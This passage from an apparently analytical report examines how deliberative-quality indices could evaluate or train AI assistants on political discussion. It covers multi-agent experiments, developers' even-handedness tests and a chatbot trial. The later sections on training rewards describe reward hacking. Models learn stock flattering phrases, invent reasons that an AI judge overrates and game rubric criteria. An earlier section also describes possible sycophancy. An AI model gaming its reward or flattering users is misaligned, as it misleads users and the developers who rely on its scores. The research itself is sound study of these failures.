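The shopkeeper and the cyclist disagree about what matters and, to about the same degree, about what to do. The pensioners care about the same things, but their rankings of the policies are unrelated, perhaps because one of them copied hers from a party leaflet. The average gap is 0.45, so the DRI for these two pairs is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. (A real group of four would have six pairs.)

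Suppose the discussion leads the pensioner with the leaflet to work out which policy serves the things she cares about. The similarity of the pensioners' preferences rises to 0.7 and their gap falls to 0.1. The DRI is now 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, although the shopkeeper and the cyclist disagree as sharply as before. Deliberative theorists call a shared understanding of how considerations bear on a choice *meta-consensus*. People can have it without agreeing on the choice.

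But the pensioners could also have closed the gap by keeping their rankings and changing their considerations until these were nearly unrelated too. If the similarity of their considerations fell to 0.1, the DRI would again be 0.8. People who invent reasons to suit their conclusions can therefore score as well as people who reason their way to one, at least when researchers look only at the DRI.

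The evidence from real discussions is fairly good. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues analysed. In a citizens' jury on the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, the score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys.

Conformity probably doesn't explain the increases, because participants answered in private and even pairs who still disagreed became more consistent. It is harder to tell how much came from discussion and how much from the information organisers provided. All the forums were in Western countries.

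### Groups of models that talk well

Flechtner used the DRI to test whether language models that produce good discussion also gain in shared reasoning. He ran groups of five AI agents in DelibSim, a simulation environment introduced in *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026). The topics came from 12 citizens' assemblies whose human participants had answered the same surveys. He used 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two that mixed models from different developers.

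Each configuration ran five times on each topic under three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs. In the first, the agents answered the survey twice without discussion. In the second, they received a prompt to deliberate for two rounds, with no explanation of what deliberating meant. In the third, the prompt also included instructions to be respectful, give reasons, consider the common good and engage with one another's arguments.

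| | Groups of models | People |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of opinion before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The gain and the diversity figures for models come from the condition with detailed instructions. Diversity is the average distance between two members' survey answers, and by this measure the agents began with about a third of the variety found among people. Discussion brought people's answers closer together but moved the agents' answers slightly apart. Mixing models from different developers raised the agents' starting diversity only to about 9.5.

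According to Flechtner, the agents made many polite, well-justified contributions but seldom defended incompatible positions. They mostly elaborated different parts of a view they already shared. A developer who looked only at the AQuA scores might still conclude that the agents had deliberated almost as well as people.

The gain in DRI also varied a lot by topic. It was largest, about 0.24, for a dispute over a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative for Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that models do better on practical questions than on ethically contested ones, but with only 12 topics the evidence is only suggestive.

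Some of the table's comparisons are weaker than they look. The human AQuA score comes from Europolis, where people discussed immigration and climate change, so the agents and the people discussed different topics. The agents' gain in DRI is relative to agents who only retook the survey, while the human gain is a simple before-and-after difference from assemblies that also gave people information. The 95% intervals for the two gains overlap (−0.004 to 0.076 for models and 0.026 to 0.196 for people). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

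The agents' similarity could explain their small gain. When two agents give nearly the same answers, both correlations are close to 1, so there is little gap between them for a discussion to narrow. Flechtner ran a pilot that partly tests this. He sorted the survey answers of real assembly members into five viewpoints per topic, had a model describe each viewpoint in prose, and gave each agent one of the descriptions. The pilot covered three topics and two models, in 60 discussions.

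The agents' starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but their DRI still did not improve (it fell by 0.058, which was not statistically significant). Their considerations became more alike (by 0.066), but their preferences did not. Among people, both became more alike, preferences more than considerations.

Flechtner thinks that the agents were adjusting their values to match the policies they preferred, as the pensioners might have done. The result doesn't fit this explanation well, because such adjustments should have narrowed the gaps and raised the DRI. Each agent also had instructions to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the discussion and the surveys, so an agent that kept its ranking may simply have been following them. The pilot does show that giving agents different opinions is not enough to make them reason together.

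A companion study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), which Flechtner summarises, tested 54 models individually on the surveys from 24 deliberations and compared their answers with those of 526 human participants. On average, the models scored 0.18 on the DRI and the people scored 0.34. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. They consistently outperformed 23 of the models, while the other 31 did about as well as people on average.

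The comparison favours the people, who had just finished deliberating. The models had not taken part in a discussion or read a transcript of one, so their low scores are a baseline and don't show what they could do after a discussion.

### Agents who could not hear one another

Jang and colleagues tested the link between scores and deliberation more directly, by removing the other speakers. In their debates, six agents playing Korean citizens began three on each side of a policy question and spoke in turn for three rounds. The researchers then ran the same agents in what they call sealed monologues, in which each agent also spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the text that GPT-6-sol produced in both conditions. These are the averages of the two judges:

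| | Debates | Monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification (0–3) | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.28 |

Each judge separately gave the monologues at least as high an average on all three measures. The two judges often disagreed about the justification of a single turn, so it would be rash to conclude that monologues are better. But agents in a monologue cannot listen to each other, so they did not deliberate. High scores on these indicators therefore do not show that deliberation occurred, at least for text written by this model.

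Changes of opinion did not show that deliberation took place either. Many agents changed sides in both conditions, and in five of the six models tested, the monologues, where agents heard no one else's arguments, ended with nearly the same average split as the debates. The other speakers had some effect on individual rooms, mostly on the one question that clearly divided the agents beforehand.

The researchers could also stop agents from changing sides by either reminding each agent of its starting position in one line or having it argue for that position before the debate. No agent changed sides in the 30 GPT-6-sol rooms of this kind that the judges scored. Respect averaged 1.95 in these rooms, compared with 1.25 in ten ordinary debates, where 47% of agents changed sides. Justification scores were about the same (1.98 versus 1.94), and only the common good score was lower (1.24 versus 1.31).

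These results do not show that stubbornness makes agents respectful, because an agent that knows which side it is on may be more likely to acknowledge the other side before answering it. In these rooms, 86% of agents gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% in the ordinary debates. Keeping a position is also compatible with good deliberation, so these rooms are weaker evidence against the index than the monologues are. But they do show that agents can be very respectful even when they are unlikely to change their position.

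In another experiment, Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label giving the argument's source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. A coder who scored the argument alone would give it the same score each time, even though its effect on the agents varied widely with the label.

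The simulated discussions of the reactors did not resemble the real one. Among people who chose a side, the share who wanted to resume construction barely changed during the three-day session in 2017 (from 59.3% to 59.2%). The simulated debates shifted the share by up to 18 points, and with all six models, a majority opposed resuming construction at the end. The agents' discussion was much more limited, with no experts to question, but their monologues produced similar results.

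### What defenders of the index can reply

Defenders of the DQI can point out that its designers never claimed it measures changed minds, and that a debate can follow the rules of discourse ethics without anyone switching sides. The Geneva experiment supports this defence, since opinions changed most where the discussion was poorest. The defence also limits what a developer can claim. A high score may show that an assistant gives reasons and speaks respectfully, which are good in themselves, but it does not show that anyone weighed the reasons.

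A high score is probably better evidence of deliberation in people than in language models. A councillor who answers an objection fairly has usually had to hear it and think about it, because composing a fair answer takes effort. A language model trained on many such answers can produce the same phrases when nobody has objected. Even if high scores accompanied real deliberation in every parliament, they might not do so in an assistant.

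The alternatives also have faults. A group whose members all wrongly believe that the car ban covers ambulances could have a perfect DRI, since the formula does not take into account whether a consideration is true. The result also depends on which statements the researchers put in the survey. Flechtner acknowledges that the index captures a trace of reasoning in people's answers, not the reasoning itself, and that it does not measure who had power in the discussion. He warns that a system optimised for such a measure could score well and still lack what the measure was meant to detect.

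Asking people whether a discussion went well is even less reliable. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied group discussions with AI facilitators. Participants preferred these facilitators mainly because they seemed inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitators steered the outcome.

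Supporters of the DQI can also object that a group of models differs from an assistant talking with a user. The shopkeeper brings her own experience and interests to the conversation, so the lack of diversity among copies of a model matters less. The assistant doesn't need to revise its own views about the ban, if it has any, to help her think about hers. Flechtner distinguishes between a model that contributes its own judgments to a group's reasoning and a model that people use as a tool. He thinks that what matters for a tool is the quality of its writing and its effect on people's reasoning. His results are therefore a strong reason not to let models deliberate in place of citizens, but a weak reason to distrust an assistant that explains both sides of the car ban.

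The monologues are harder to dismiss. If the shopkeeper had written that most of her customers come on foot and that she was worried about deliveries, a stock reply with two complete reasons and a courteous answer to the usual complaint about lost customers would still score well. A developer could not tell from the score whether the assistant had taken in her message, or whether the shopkeeper had reconsidered anything after reading the reply.

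## Discourse quality as a test of assistants

A developer can test an assistant's effect on political discussion by scoring the assistant's replies, how users later talk to other people, or how users' opinions change, but each of these measures is incomplete.

| What the developer scores | What this can catch | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's replies | Insults, missing reasons, one-sidedness, different facts for different users | Whether the user took any of it in |
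| The user's later conduct | Whether she gives reasons and answers opponents when the assistant is absent | Whether what she says is true, and whether the assistant steered her |
| The change in users' opinions | Whether the assistant moves people, and in which direction | Why they moved, and any benefit to people who kept their view |

### How developers test for political balance

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of replies to political questions. Neither company uses the DQI, but some of their criteria overlap with it.

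Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of opposed political requests and mainly scores its replies for even-handedness. An AI judge compares the two replies on depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The test also records refusals and acknowledgements of the other side.

In the 2025 results, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Newer models are close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that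 model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site could not find how many prompt pairs or which judge Anthropic used. In the site's own small test, a judge from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. With scores this high, the test can still detect a model that gets worse, but it can hardly rank the good ones.

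Much of the judges' agreement could also be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The six models in the 2025 test averaged about 90%. If both judges passed 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, which makes kappa about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to GPT-5 sometimes passing a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

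OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics and words each question in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then scores each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
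- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, of which o3 was the worst at 0.138. Charged questions produced the most bias, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. We can't infer much from this about political conversations, because most people are asking about something else.

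### Where these tests and the DQI differ

| DQI indicator | Nearest criterion at Anthropic | Nearest criterion at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Refusals, loosely | Unjustified refusals, loosely |
| Level of justification | Compares the depth and evidence of two replies | None |
| Content of justifications | None | None |
| Respect toward groups | None | Penalises some charged language |
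| Respect toward demands | None | Penalises dismissing the user's viewpoint |
| Respect toward counterarguments | Checks whether the reply acknowledges the other side | Penalises one-sided coverage, unless the user asked for it |
| Constructive politics | None | None |

The DQI conflicts most sharply with AI developers' standards over advice on how to vote. "Vote against it, because the old bridge can't bear the extra traffic" earns a 2 for justification on the DQI, but OpenAI's judge would probably mark it down as a political opinion. A neutral explanation of the plan suits OpenAI's test, but the 2003 DQI doesn't score it. Anthropic has also trained its models to discuss perspectives on controversial subjects without taking sides. A developer who wants to combine these standards with the DQI therefore has to decide whether the assistant should tell the shopkeeper how to vote.

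Even-handedness is a useful addition, since a DQI score cannot show that two users got different treatment. But an assistant that flatters all users equally would also count as even-handed. It could write the shopkeeper a forceful case against the ban and a cyclist an equally forceful case for it. The pair would pass, although each user had heard only the side they already favoured.

Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives would detect this, but the company treats even-handedness as the primary result. Opus 4.1 scored high for even-handedness but acknowledged the other side in fewer than half of its answers. That rate is not necessarily too low, because many of the requests were for persuasive essays, where the user wants the other side left out. The same rate would be more worrying in answers to people trying to make up their minds.

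Neither test checks whether the claims in a reply are true. Anthropic lists accuracy among the behaviours it wants, but comparing the strength of evidence in two replies could penalise an honest model. If engineers have found that the bridge is too weak and there is no equally serious finding on the other side, the better-informed pair of replies will look uneven.

Anthropic's balance test also scores only one reply to one short prompt, so an assistant that starts out fair but gives in once the shopkeeper insists could still score 99%. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced tests of longer conversations about election integrity, but these are separate from the balance test.

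### The DeepMind trial of a reflection chatbot

The benchmark that Enríquez and colleagues call for would have to show whether AI helps citizens talk to one another. A score for an assistant's replies cannot show that, because it doesn't measure what citizens do next. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this directly in their trial of a chatbot that prepared people for group discussions.

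The 1,173 participants first read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting local police use live facial recognition in public. For the next seven minutes, some talked to the chatbot (a version of Google's Gemma 4 model), some answered similar questions alone in writing, and others watched the unrelated video. The group discussions lasted ten minutes, with no AI present, and everyone in a group had prepared in the same way.

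The chatbot was instructed to help people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was not allowed to argue for a side or praise the user's position, and it had to keep to two or three sentences. It mostly asked questions, but it could also make observations and raise a competing consideration. One participant thought that people who receive public help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how this fitted with the fact that people may need health care before they can work. The participant replied that the argument now seemed "somewhat circular".

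Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the DQI than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. These are small to moderate effects. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The writing groups showed no detectable gain, so time to think does not explain the result.

The gain was concentrated in the 303 groups whose members disagreed beforehand. Among these, the chatbot groups scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the video groups, while the difference was close to zero among the 88 one-sided groups. A smaller gain in one-sided groups is plausible because people who already agree have fewer counterarguments to answer. But the estimate for those groups is too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the one in the divided groups.

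No single indicator was significantly higher than in the video groups, so it is also unclear what improved. Justification and constructive politics came closest (both p ≈ 0.08). Justification was significantly higher than in the writing groups (p = 0.035), but Li and colleagues ran 21 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and about one in twenty would be significant by chance. The evidence that the total score improved is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular indicator did.

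### Who scored the discussions

Gemma 4 also scored the messages. This is less worrying than a model grading its own writing, since people typed all of them. But participants may have picked up Gemma's way of arguing in those seven minutes, and Gemma may have given them higher scores for it.

Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro score all the messages again. The two models' group totals correlated at 0.88, but both models come from Google and may share tastes. A better check used three human raters for each of 108 messages. These are the correlations between their combined scores and Gemma's:

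| Score | Correlation with human raters |
|---|---|
| Total | 0.70 |
| Level of justification | 0.74 |
| Constructive politics | 0.63 |
| Respect toward demands | 0.61 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0.49 |
| Content of justifications | 0.31 |
| Respect toward groups | 0.05 |

The figure for groups is low partly because most messages were neutral about groups, as in Liu's excerpts from the Commons. The total seems accurate enough for comparing averages, but 108 messages across three conditions are far too few to show whether human coders would have found the same gain.

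The judge's instructions also differed from the 2003 rules in ways that suit ordinary conversation. The judge scored any message relevant to the policy, whether or not it contained a demand, and gave a 0 to messages that did not address counterarguments, even when nobody had raised one.

### Better conduct without a change of mind

Two participants in the trial strongly opposed facial recognition, choosing 1 out of 7 at both the start and the end. The one who had only written down her thoughts contributed short anecdotes about police abuse, and her messages averaged 3.8 on the DQI. The one who had talked to the chatbot weighed the loss of privacy against the chance of finding criminals and missing people, and averaged 7.4. Li and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so the size of the gap means little, but a survey of opinions would have shown no difference between them.

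The same was true of the whole trial. Before the discussion, 30% of chatbot users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of people who had watched the video. By the end, ratings in all three conditions had changed by about the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on the seven-point scale. The chatbot seems to have led some people to rethink earlier without increasing the overall change. Chatbot users also reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than video watchers did, but this difference was no longer significant after the discussion.

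Scoring the assistant's replies could also have missed the benefit, because a question such as "How would this work in practice?" adds nothing to a reply's score on the 2003 DQI and lowers its score on AQuA. A developer who used either score to choose between assistants might reject the one that helped people argue better.

Li and colleagues point out that the result does not carry over to ordinary assistants, because developers build those to answer questions. The shopkeeper asked how to vote, and she might close the chat if she got seven minutes of questions instead. In the study, the discussion also followed immediately, but her public meeting may be a week away, with neighbours who have prepared differently or not at all.

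### DeliberationBench and changes of opinion

A developer who judges an assistant by its effect on opinions needs a standard for which changes are good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses it in groups, and then answers the survey again. People who disagree about tax reform may still accept that this process is a fair way to change one's mind about it.

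Hewitt and colleagues used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics including voting rules, energy, taxes, benefits and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed proposals and the rest chatted about travel. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners, not to persuade.

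About 44% of the people who discussed proposals thought the conversation had changed their views. Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction in the conversations as it had in the polls. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the proposals probably caused it.

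The standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 points after the polls but rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points after the conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points after the polls but stayed about the same after the conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the widening, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot that flattered both sides equally would push them apart without changing the average view. But they did not test this explanation, and some of their results count against it. People with different starting views still tended to move in the direction of the polls. The widening was also not significantly greater than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on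 everyday decisions, an ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together.

The six models had about the same effect on opinions, although users liked some much more than others. For example, users rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities. This is another reason not to treat users' ratings as a measure of influence.

### Why agreement with a poll is a poor target

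Hewitt and colleagues present DeliberationBench as a tool for evaluation and monitoring, and they advise against optimising models for it. Their main reason is that the benchmark would give the same result for two processes that move opinions in the same direction by different means. A poll may persuade people with balanced briefings and questions to competing experts, while a chatbot might cause the same shift with misleading claims or pressure.

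Hewitt and colleagues also think an assistant could sometimes do better than a poll. If a poll's participants became more supportive of a car ban because nobody had told them about the bridge, an assistant that mentioned the bridge would move opinion the other way and lose points. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each difference between the assistant's effect on opinion and the poll's, and being especially suspicious of any that benefits the model's developer.

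Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the standard. Experts have to choose the briefing material for a poll, and no choice is entirely neutral. The polls and the experiment were all American, and the ideal behind them comes from Western liberal democracy. Results also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years of the last poll.

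These objections are weaker against occasional monitoring than against optimisation. A large departure from the polls shows a developer what to investigate, even if the assistant turns out to be right. Agreement is less informative, because a biased assistant would also do well if its leanings happened to match the direction of the polls, and one trained on the benchmark could learn which way to push.

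### A set of tests for the car ban

A developer would need more than one measurement to support everything they might want to claim about an assistant that discusses the car ban. A reasonable set would contain six tests.

| Test | What the developer does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paired users | Sends the same question from the shopkeeper and a cyclist, and checks the replies against the plan and the engineers' report | Both sides get the same true facts |
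| Adapted DQI | Has an AI judge score reasons and answers to the main opposing arguments, while people code a sample | The assistant explains itself and addresses the other side |
| Changed details | Rewrites the shopkeeper's message so that her customers come on foot and deliveries are the problem | The assistant uses what she tells it |
| Pressure | Has her repeat that the plan is idiotic, and in another run gives her a new argument | The assistant changes its advice for reasons, not for insistence |
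| Group discussion | Randomly gives residents the assistant, the council's leaflet or an unrelated task, then has supporters and opponents talk | The assistant helps people discuss the ban with one another |
| Opinion survey | Asks the same residents about their views and the plan's contents, before and after | People learn the facts, and the assistant does not drive them apart |

The tests of replies are cheap enough to run on every new version of the assistant, but the group discussion needs many more people than a developer might expect. Li and colleagues had about 130 groups in each condition, which gave them at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. At their rate of pay, a trial of that size costs roughly $12,000 in wages before bonuses. A large developer can easily afford this once or twice a year, though finding nearly 1,200 willing residents of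 one city would be harder. Human or machine coders of the discussions should not be told which residents used the assistant.

Nobody has held a deliberative poll on this ban, so the survey has no standard for judging the direction in which opinions moved. The developer could organise a poll or use the results of one from another city, but that city's bridges may be sound, in which case its results might not apply. Without a poll, the survey can still measure how far opinions moved, whether they spread out, and whether more people now know that the plan exempts ambulances.

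Adding the six results together would hide the failures that matter most. An assistant that tells only opponents of the ban about the bridge should fail, however well its users behave in the discussion. Other results need interpretation. If residents who used the assistant turn against the ban, someone has to read the conversations to find out whether it pushed them or told them something important that the leaflet left out.

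## Discourse quality as a training reward

No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant on the DQI or AQuA. The closest experiments reward models for civility, for general argument quality, or for meeting written criteria in fields such as medicine. Any prediction about whether a high DQI score would still indicate good discourse after training is therefore partly a guess, based on those experiments and the DQI's coding rules.

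### The reward formula

A developer who tried it would probably use a reward of this form:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the user's message and $y$ is the assistant's reply. The score $s_k$ is the AI judge's score for the reply on indicator $k$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is that indicator's weight. The last term penalizes drift from the original model. It compares how likely the model in training ($\pi$) is to write this reply with how likely the original model ($\pi_0$) was, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) used this formula with two scores in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*.

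The penalty is there because the original model already writes fluent and mostly sensible replies, which training on the score alone could ruin. But it applies to good and bad changes alike. Suppose seven indicators each have a weight of 1/7, and 5% of the original model's replies contain the phrase "you raise an important issue", which lifts respect toward counterarguments from 0 to the top code. The phrase then adds 1/7 of a point to the score. If training fully maximises the reward, it multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{(1/7)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, about 48% of replies would contain it, and with $\beta = 0.02$, more than 98% would. A larger penalty would hold back the phrase and the warning about the bridge equally.

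### Why picking the highest score can pick a worse reply

Suppose that the assistant writes several replies to the shopkeeper, an AI judge scores them out of 10, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. There are three kinds of reply:

- **Ordinary (78% of replies):** it gives one sound reason. Its true quality is 6 and the judge gives it a 6.
- **Good (20%):** it warns her about the bridge and answers her point about customers. Its true quality is 7 and the judge gives it a 7.
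- **Overrated (2%):** it invents a second reason and compliments her argument without answering it. Its true quality is 4, but the judge gives it an 8.

| Replies to choose from | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.24 | 6.16 |
| 4 | 6.71 | 6.40 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 6.15 |
| 64 | 7.73 | 4.82 |

Having the judge choose from four replies improves quality, because one of them is usually good. The judge scores 98% of replies perfectly, but with 64 replies there is a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) that it overrates at least one, and it always chooses an overrated reply if there is one. Down the table, the judge's score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Reinforcement learning can cause the same decline faster, because each round of training makes the chosen kind of reply more common in the next.

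Real models follow this pattern. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising a model against a learned reward eventually lowers its score on a better reward.

### What happened with written criteria

The DQI is a set of written criteria, so the most relevant evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and an AI judge decided which ones an answer met. Some runs used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and others a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models also scored the answers, but training did not use its scores.

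Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, credited answers with things they had not stated, and accepted material that was merely on the right topic. All three would matter when scoring level of justification, especially because the DQI lets coders fill in obvious missing steps, which a generous judge could use to justify giving too much credit.

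The second problem was the criteria themselves, and a stronger judge did not solve it. On medical questions, frontier models using the criteria preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, the same frontier models preferred the original's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

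Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the weighting may explain this result. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or long-winded. They did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained each version only once. Still, the DQI has the same imbalance, since a false claim or an irrelevant paragraph lowers none of its scores.

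Correcting one fault can also produce another. In Lamparth (2026), *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty on length made a model's answers shorter but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth proves that a correction that works and one that only replaces one fault with another can look identical when a developer tests them on existing replies. A developer who fixes the DQI's instructions therefore has to test the fix on replies from a model trained with the new instructions.

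### Training models to argue more civilly

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained a model to rewrite uncivil or confused arguments from online discussions, using a reward that combined two scores. The first came from a classifier that judged whether the rewrite was appropriate, meaning free of faults such as excessive emotion, unclear reasoning or a lack of openness to other views. The second measured how much of the original's content the rewrite kept. The researchers tested four weightings of the two scores on 225 arguments.

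There was a trade-off between the two scores. The version trained only for appropriateness made 96% of the arguments acceptable to the classifier, but human annotators gave it 2.65 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. The version with the most weight on content got 4.75 for meaning but made only 37% acceptable. When annotators ranked six rewrites of each argument by overall quality, the appropriateness-only version came first on average, ahead of rewrites by people, and the version that preserved the most meaning came last.

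The annotators were judging as readers, and the original writers might have disagreed with them. In rare cases, mostly with short arguments, the version they liked best reversed the writer's position or replaced it with a remark that there are different points of view. The shopkeeper's "This idiotic ban will ruin me" might become "The ban raises concerns on both sides." Forum readers may well prefer the second sentence, but it drops her claim that the ban will ruin her.

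Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this. Their model suggests small edits that a writer can accept or reject one at a time. An edit earns the reward only if it keeps the sentence's meaning, reads fluently, and resembles the edits people make. This worked well for a single round. The researchers then fed the output back into the model for 11 rounds. Individual edits stayed close to the sentences they changed, but the argument as a whole moved steadily away from the original and became less fluent, ending in what they call "a generic state of appropriateness". Evaluators nevertheless ranked the eleventh version first for 82% of arguments.

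Minimum levels can fail to prevent a large change, because many small changes can each pass and still add up. Human ratings can also miss the problem, as they did here.

### Training models on argument quality

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the work closest to training an assistant on the DQI. It tests whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about each of 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels, from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs on 15 aspects of argument quality, covering logic, rhetoric and the handling of disagreement, and its overall preference was the reward.

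The model learned to sound decisive. It used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas also became more stable. Swapping the order of the options changed 14.3% of these verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards.

The model's judgment did not improve after training. On posts from people asking for advice about a conflict, it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

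The changes are modest, the model is small, and each version was trained only once. The model was also its own judge, so training with a separate judge might have changed it differently. Still, where people clearly preferred one of two human-written arguments, the judge usually agreed with them. The loss of "though" and "even if" suggests less respect for counterarguments, since speakers use such words to concede a point, but a model can also concede one without them.

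Two other projects come close to using discourse quality as a reward. *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024) fine-tuned models on political argument and studied how they reproduced justification and reciprocity, citing Steenbergen and colleagues, but it does not appear to have used either as a reward. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a kind of deliberation. They trained an AI judge to write out a discussion among several imaginary evaluators before giving its verdict. The judge earned part of its reward when evaluators changed their position in response to an argument, but only if the change led to the correct verdict. It was penalized when the discussion led a correct majority to a wrong answer.

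The resulting judge outperformed specialised judges up to five times its size on four benchmarks. The discussion score was one of several rewards, so it may have contributed little to this result. The design is still sensible because it does not reward a change of mind for its own sake. But it requires knowing the right verdict, and there is no right verdict for the shopkeeper's question about how to vote.

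### Ranking comments by constructiveness

A developer can also use a quality score to choose among texts people have already written. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, showed 460 American news readers ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide. Some readers saw the newspaper's own selection, and others saw the comments a classifier had scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity (asking questions to understand someone better), or personal stories.

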